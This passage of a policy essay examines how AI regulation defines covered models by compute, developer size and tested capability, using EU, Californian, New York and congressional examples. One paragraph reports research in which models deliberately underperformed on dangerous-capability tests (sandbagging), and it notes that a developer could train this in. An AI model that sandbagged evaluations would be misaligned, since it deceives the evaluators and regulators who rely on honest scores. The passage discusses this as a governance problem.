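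They also worry that developers will stop training at the threshold and release worse models, with more errors and bias. Some might, but extra training doesn't reliably reduce bias, and a developer with a visibly worse model would lose customers. The notch calculation for an imaginary developer suggested that this temptation is mostly limited to those who had planned to finish not far above the threshold.

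Lenhart, Adams and colleagues report a more basic objection from scholars, who argue that misinformation, bias and invasions of privacy can come from general-purpose models of any size. A compute threshold isn't even a good first filter for those harms. It makes more sense for dangers that only the most capable models are likely to pose, and lawmakers who care about both need separate rules for harms that smaller models can also cause.

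### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), propose that regulation target AI companies instead of individual models. A law might apply to any developer that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development. Its duties would cover all the developer's models, including those used only internally, regardless of how much compute each one took to train.

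A developer can keep a single training run below a legal threshold much more easily than it can keep its total spending below one. With H100 chips running at half their peak speed and costing $2 an hour, a run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours, or $112 million. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, enough to pay for nearly 90 such runs. Much of that money presumably went on serving customers and on experiments. Still, Anthropic could hardly run its business under any plausible spending threshold, although it can train a leading model under California's compute threshold.

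The same calculation shows a flaw in New York's original cost test. At $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs just over the $100 million limit. If the hourly price of the same chips fell to $1, the run would cost $56 million and the law would no longer cover it, although the model would be identical.

Tests based on the company can also misclassify developers. A $1 billion threshold for spending on compute alone would have missed Anthropic in 2023, when it spent $433 million. A revenue threshold can miss a new laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing yet, and it can cover a large company that trains only modest models. A firm near the threshold might also try to move its research into a separate company, so SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates along with its own.

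California and New York already consider a company's size, but only after one of its models has passed 10^26 FLOP. A developer with $5 billion in revenue whose models all stayed under that figure would have no duties under either law. The revenue tests spare small companies but do not extend the laws to developers that stay under the compute line by training efficiently. To cover those developers, lawmakers would have to make company size a trigger by itself or, as Anthropic proposes, set a lower compute line for large developers than for small ones.

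## AI models defined by capability

Lawmakers use training compute and company size as proxies for what a model can do. A law can also name the ability itself, for instance by covering any model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. A capability threshold avoids mismatches between the proxy and the ability, but someone has to find out what each model can do, which is much harder than counting the operations used to train it.

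### High-impact capabilities in the EU

The EU AI Act's class of general-purpose models with systemic risk is, in principle, defined by capability. Article 51 puts a model in the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Using training compute as a proxy, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities.

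Because the definition is relative, a model can match the leaders one year and trail them the next without changing. Its provider could then argue that it no longer belongs in the class, although it is as dangerous as before. The Act also doesn't specify how close a model must be to the leaders to count as a match, or how to treat one that leads in coding but trails in biology.

The Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider:

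- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or substitutes such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's adaptability, its autonomy and the tools it can use;
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
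- the number of registered end users.

Of the criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, only the evaluation results measure ability directly. The first three describe what went into the model, and the last two describe how many people use it. The annex sets no weights or minimum scores, so it works as a standard rather than a rule. A popular model of modest ability might be classified as posing systemic risk, because Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model for "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the leading models.

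A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. If the Commission has designated the model, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new, detailed and objective reasons. Newer models may have overtaken it by then, which could be a good reason under a relative definition.

### Three bills in Congress

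Members of Congress put forward three major proposals on frontier AI in 2026, none of which is law. Under all three, a model's capabilities would matter mainly after the model is covered.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act defines the models it covers by training compute. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from her office describes the July version, which she has since revised. That version covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on "large" developers, which have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. This definition would cover a well-funded laboratory with relatively low revenue, which California's $500 million revenue test misses.

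The bill uses capability in its definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. It must do so by giving help with certain weapons that isn't publicly available elsewhere, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The Commerce Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use after finding that such a risk is present or impending.

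That power applies only to frontier models. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would not be covered even if tests showed that it could help someone build a biological weapon. The July version also let officials raise the compute threshold by rule, but not lower it. This is a serious gap, because Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations.

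Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and considers the SAFE AI Act draft the strongest of the three.

| Bill | Who tests the models | What the government could do |
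|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Independent verification organizations | Restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organizations | Refuse to approve a release |
| SAFE AI draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release and limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI draft depends most on measuring capability, because models would have to meet government standards before their developers could use them, even internally. Most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency power would start almost at once. One sponsor described that power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

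Earlier bills included capability in the definition itself. In the U.S. Congress, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have covered a model only if it used more than 10^26 operations, was available in the United States, and was either "broadly capable" or designed for outputs in fields such as biology and cyber operations. Because a model had to meet all three conditions, the bill was narrower than a plain compute threshold, and it would not have covered a small model built to design pathogens. The Commerce Department would have had to recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models could do. Under a 2025 bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier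 AI*.

### What a test result depends on

Some AI developers already set capability thresholds for themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, they name dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training create and use biological weapons. An evaluator can test for this ability by asking novices to carry out a simulated version of the key steps, some with the model and some without, and comparing their success rates.

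Suppose that 3 of 30 novices succeed without the model and 9 of 30 with it. The model seems to add 20 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.1 × 0.9/30 + 0.3 × 0.7/30) = 0.1,

or 10 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from zero to 40 points. A regulator that wanted a firmer answer would need several hundred volunteers, for every new model.

The result of a capability test also depends on how many attempts the model gets. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* explains that the model counted as completing the test because it finished all the steps in at least one of ten attempts. A model that succeeds in 10 percent of attempts has a 65 percent chance of passing such a test (1 − 0.9^10). Scoring by best attempt or by success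 rate can be reasonable, because an attacker who can retry unnoticed needs only one success, while an attacker whom a single failure would expose needs a reliable tool.

Test results also depend on the prompt and on the tools the model can use. A model that can run code and search the web will solve problems that it fails without them, and customers keep building better tools after release. A model tested in March may therefore do more in September with the same parameters. Annex XIII mentions the tools a model can use, but a regulator would have to decide which tools to test it with.

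A model can also be made to score below its ability. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues instructed leading models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, and the models did so while keeping their scores on general tests. A developer that wanted to stay under a capability threshold could train this behavior into a model. That would be fraud, but an evaluator who sees only the answers would have trouble distinguishing deliberate underperformance from a lack of knowledge.

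### Noise near the line

Even an honest test with fixed rules gives a noisy score. Suppose a law covers models that solve at least 80 percent of the tasks on a 200-task test, and a model's true success rate on tasks of this kind is 78 percent. The standard deviation of its score is

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 200) ≈ 0.029,

or 2.9 points. The threshold is less than one standard deviation away, so the model will land on or over it a little more than a quarter of the time. As with poker hands, a longer test reduces the role of luck.

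| Tasks in the test | Model with a true rate of 78% scores 80% or more | Model with a true rate of 82% scores below 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 28% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

Two thousand good tasks would be expensive, since experts have to write and check each one. A developer can also exploit the noise in the scores. If the 82 percent model takes four different 200-task versions of the test and its developer reports only the lowest score, the model has a 59 percent chance of appearing to be below the line. To prevent this, the law would have to limit the number of tests or count all the results.

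Measurement noise softens the notch that a sharp line creates. To be fairly sure of staying outside the law, a developer would have to aim for a true rate of about 75 percent, and it would still be covered about 6 percent of the time. Compute estimates also have errors, but a developer can rerun the calculation from its own logs.

### Tests that wear out

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, was for a time the standard measure of coding ability. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. A statute that had set its threshold as a score on this benchmark would then have depended on a poor measure of coding ability.

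Tests also become too easy. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete half the time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) argues that the strongest models were exhausting METR's tasks by early 2026. Once a model solves almost everything, the test shows only a minimum level of ability. This is a particular problem for safety because developers had used low scores to argue that their models had not reached dangerous levels. The title of one METR report describes research-related capabilities as "harder to measure".

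The SAFE AI draft raises a harder version of the measurement problem. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". To enforce a cap on capability growth, officials would need a scale on which a ten-point gain this year represents the same improvement as a ten-point gain last year.

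Epoch AI's Capabilities Index comes closest to measuring model capability on one scale, using an approach that grew out of a method by Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. Anthropic has calculated similar scores for its own models. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, outsiders can't compare those scores directly with Epoch AI's because Anthropic included internal benchmarks.

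That article also shows how much a growth rate depends on the analyst's choices. If the analyst dates the change in trend to the release of Claude Opus 4.5, the growth rate of Anthropic's models rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If the analyst dates it one model later, to Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 15.7 to 67.4. Under a legal cap of 40 points a year, Anthropic would comply on the first calculation but not on the second.

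Measurement error adds to the problem. The article estimates by eye that Opus 4.6 scores about 153 and Mythos Preview, released two months later, about 161. If each score had an independent error as large as the one for Gemini 3 Pro, the true gain could be anywhere from about 3 to 13 points, or 19 to 77 points a year. The error in the gain is probably smaller, because both models take many of the same tests. But it still matters more for a cap on growth, which compares models over months, than for a plain capability threshold, which needs only one score.

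Officials could instead limit inputs, which the SAFE AI draft also permits, but a cap on training compute alone would probably not hold capabilities to a chosen pace. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than compute to recent gains. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a cap on compute for both research and training might be more effective.

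### Fair notice

Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use but can only guess what the finished model will be able to do. It can test partly trained versions and extrapolate from smaller models, but it might still spend more than $100 million on a training run and then learn that it can't release the model.

This happened in a mild form in 2026, when the government asked OpenAI to start with a small group of trusted partners instead of releasing GPT-5.6 openly as planned, as the Center for American Progress recounts. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. In August, several senators asked the administration to explain its "public process and standards" for deciding when a model poses enough risk to justify restrictions, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office. Nvidia was in a similar position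 in 2025, when the government restricted its H20 chip by letter although the chip met every published limit.

Under the US Constitution, a law can be void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it leaves officials free to enforce it arbitrarily. Courts apply this test more strictly to criminal laws than to civil rules for businesses. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld an ordinance that required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The justices reasoned that a business can be expected to read the law before acting, and may be able to ask officials what it means.

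In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal law for vagueness. The provision lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and then decide whether that version was risky enough, and the Court found both steps uncertain. It added that a standard such as "substantial risk" is usually acceptable when judges apply it to what somebody actually did.

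A finding of catastrophic risk falls between these two situations, because officials would examine a real model but estimate its part in an incident that hasn't happened. Courts would probably strike down a statute that imprisoned people for releasing a "dangerously capable" model, since a developer couldn't know which abilities counted, on which test or at what score, but they would probably uphold one that only required the developer to write a report.

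In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against two broadcasters because the agency had adopted its stricter policy only after the broadcasts. A developer that released a model before officials announced their standard would likewise have a strong defense against a penalty under it.

A law can also meet the constitutional minimum and still be hard to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, nobody had settled which incidents were "critical" enough to report. The FRONTIER Act does list what counts as an incident, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a discussion on LessWrong, notes that three of the four triggers require no harm. One of them, loss of control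 of a model, is open to interpretation. An agent that deletes the wrong files but stops when its user tells it to could be a boundary case.

### Designation and safe harbors

Lawmakers can solve much of the notice problem by imposing the duty only after an official names the model. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer breaks the emergency provision only by violating an order, which must state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. A $10 million daily fine is easier to defend when the developer has already received the order.

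Designation can work for lighter duties too. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) contains a section headed "Designation of covered models". The bill would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

The main objection to designation is that it can come too late. An official who waits for test results may designate a model after thousands of people have downloaded it. Requiring tests before release avoids this only if the testers can keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology criticized a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, because developers could release them anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The rule's strictness would then depend on CAISI's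 staffing. Designation also leaves a developer unable to know, before it spends money on a model, whether it will be able to sell it.

A safe harbor helps developers plan. The law could promise that a model scoring below 70 percent on an official test has no extra duties, and that a model scoring above 90 percent has all of them. Officials would review each model in between. With 200 tasks, a model whose true rate is 80 percent would score below 70 less than once in a thousand tests, so noise would rarely decide anything important. But the 70 percent line is again a sharp one, and developers would aim to score just below it, so officials would have to run the test themselves, with tasks that developers haven't seen.

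*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a scale with more levels, modeled on the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Agencies would set levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, each with its own required safeguards. This would replace one large jump in requirements with several smaller ones. The comparison with biology is imperfect because scientists have studied anthrax for more than a century, while an evaluator may have a few weeks with a new model. The framework would also give the agencies six months to publish the levels, a short time for abilities that nobody yet measures reliably.

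### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also move a model below a capability threshold by weakening the dangerous capability. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. Moonshot said it wanted to limit misuse, and there is no sign that it was trying to get under a legal threshold.

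A law covering models that scored 85 percent or more would no longer have applied to Kimi after the change. The law would have worked, because the model had become worse at the capability it targeted. By contrast, when Pace-O-Matic added a memory game to its machines, customers could still gamble as before. It is harder to escape a law through redesign when the law covers the hazard itself, provided the test measures that hazard well.

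The size of the improvement is less clear. Kimi's predecessor scored 33 percent, so the new model is still far better at hacking. Its failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker with an 81 percent chance of success on each would have a 96 percent chance of succeeding within two tries. The real figure is probably lower, because some of the failures will be on tasks the model can never do.

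Moonshot also published the model's weights in November, so anyone with enough chips can train it further on the material that Moonshot left out. A test of the released version would not measure what the model could do after that training. An evaluator could do some of the retraining before scoring the model, but the law would have to specify how much, and a determined attacker might do more.
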